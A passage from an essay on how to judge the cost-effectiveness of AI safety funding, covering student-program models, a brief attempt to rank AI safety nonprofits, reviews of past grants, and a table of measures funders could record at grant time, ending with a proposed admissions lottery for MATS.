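The quality weight strongly affects the result and is hard to check. The models used grants to individual researchers as a baseline. One year of funding for a scientist came to about 87 researcher-years, compared with about 8 for five years of funding for a PhD student. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* couldn't see where this roughly tenfold gap came from, because every input for ability in the code seemed to be set to one. The reader could raise this question because the code was public. The gap may have a good explanation elsewhere in the model.

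A program could also improve its score without doing any good, either by admitting people who had already decided to work on AI safety and counting their careers as its own result, or by steering people toward well-staffed topics where jobs are easy to find. The models' formula includes only the researchers a program adds, which should deal with the first problem, but somebody still has to estimate that number.

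### Comparing organizations and past grants

In May 2025 Lydia Nottingham spent about 20 hours trying to evaluate AI safety organizations the way GiveWell evaluates charities. *GiveWell for AI safety* (Nottingham, 2025) lists 13 nonprofits whose work might help make superhuman AI safe. Six of them were publicly asking for donations, and Nottingham couldn't say which of the six was best. The project produced a useful classification of the groups' aims, but no cost-effectiveness figures.

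Twenty hours is a very short time for this, and Nottingham expected to reach different conclusions after a hundred. Public information was also scarce. On Manifund, a website where donors can fund such projects, the only evidence was often the organization's own appeal, and sometimes the fact that nobody else had funded the project. Donors tend to worry that a project isn't worthwhile if the big funders have passed on it. Nottingham couldn't check whether that worry was justified, because those funders seldom explain their decisions in public.

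The big funders do make some cost-effectiveness estimates. In the 2025 forum discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, one person wrote that nobody had made even rough estimates for AI safety groups, then corrected this when a reader pointed out that the researcher Nuño Sempere had done so in 2021. Somebody from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, added that it uses such estimates too, though donors can check them only if they can see them.

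Sempere also reviewed grants made in 2018 and 2019 by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers and small projects. A reviewer can find out whether people finished the work they proposed, but still has to judge whether the work mattered.

Reviewers might treat later funding as a sign of success, but it is only weak evidence that a project reduced any risk. For example, Manifund gave the research group Timaeus a start-up grant, and Coefficient Giving funded it several months later. The later grant shows that a second funder liked the project. It is even weaker evidence of reduced risk if both funders consulted the same experts or if the first grant influenced the second funder.

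### What a funder could record now

Funders learn more from a bad result on one of these measures than from a good one. If a training program's graduates all leave the field, or nobody uses a new method, the grant almost certainly did little to reduce the risk, whereas if the graduates stay and companies adopt the method, it may have helped. Even crude proxies are therefore worth collecting to identify projects that fail early. An outsider should collect them where possible, given what happened with the chlorine dispensers.

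When a funder makes a grant, it can easily record much of the information that a later evaluation would need and that would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

| Measure | Record when making the grant | Check later |
|---|---|---|
| Careers | Who was just above and just below the cutoff for admission | Where people in both groups work |
| Research | Each reviewer's score, before the reviewers talk to each other | Whether the projects with higher scores produced results that others confirmed |
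| Adoption | What the company or government was already planning | Whether it uses the method, and how much sooner because of the grant |
| Safety tests | The exact test, and how current models do on it | How new models do on the same test, and how often they suspect it |
| Harmful side effects | How the work could help somebody build more powerful AI | Whether anybody used it for that |

The funder could also attach probabilities to the results it expects, as GiveWell does. People can score a forecast that two AI companies have a 40% chance of using a method by the end of 2028, but not a forecast of how much the method reduces the chance of catastrophe.

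The comparison of careers may be the easiest to set up. In 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and had about 63 more people on its waiting list. If 80% of the people with offers later worked in AI safety, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list, groups of this size would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The people with offers were probably stronger candidates, so some of the difference would not be due to the program. MATS could avoid this problem by filling its last few places by lottery from applicants it considers about equally good. This would be a small randomized trial of the program's effect on careers, although MATS might have to combine several years of lotteries to get a clear answer.
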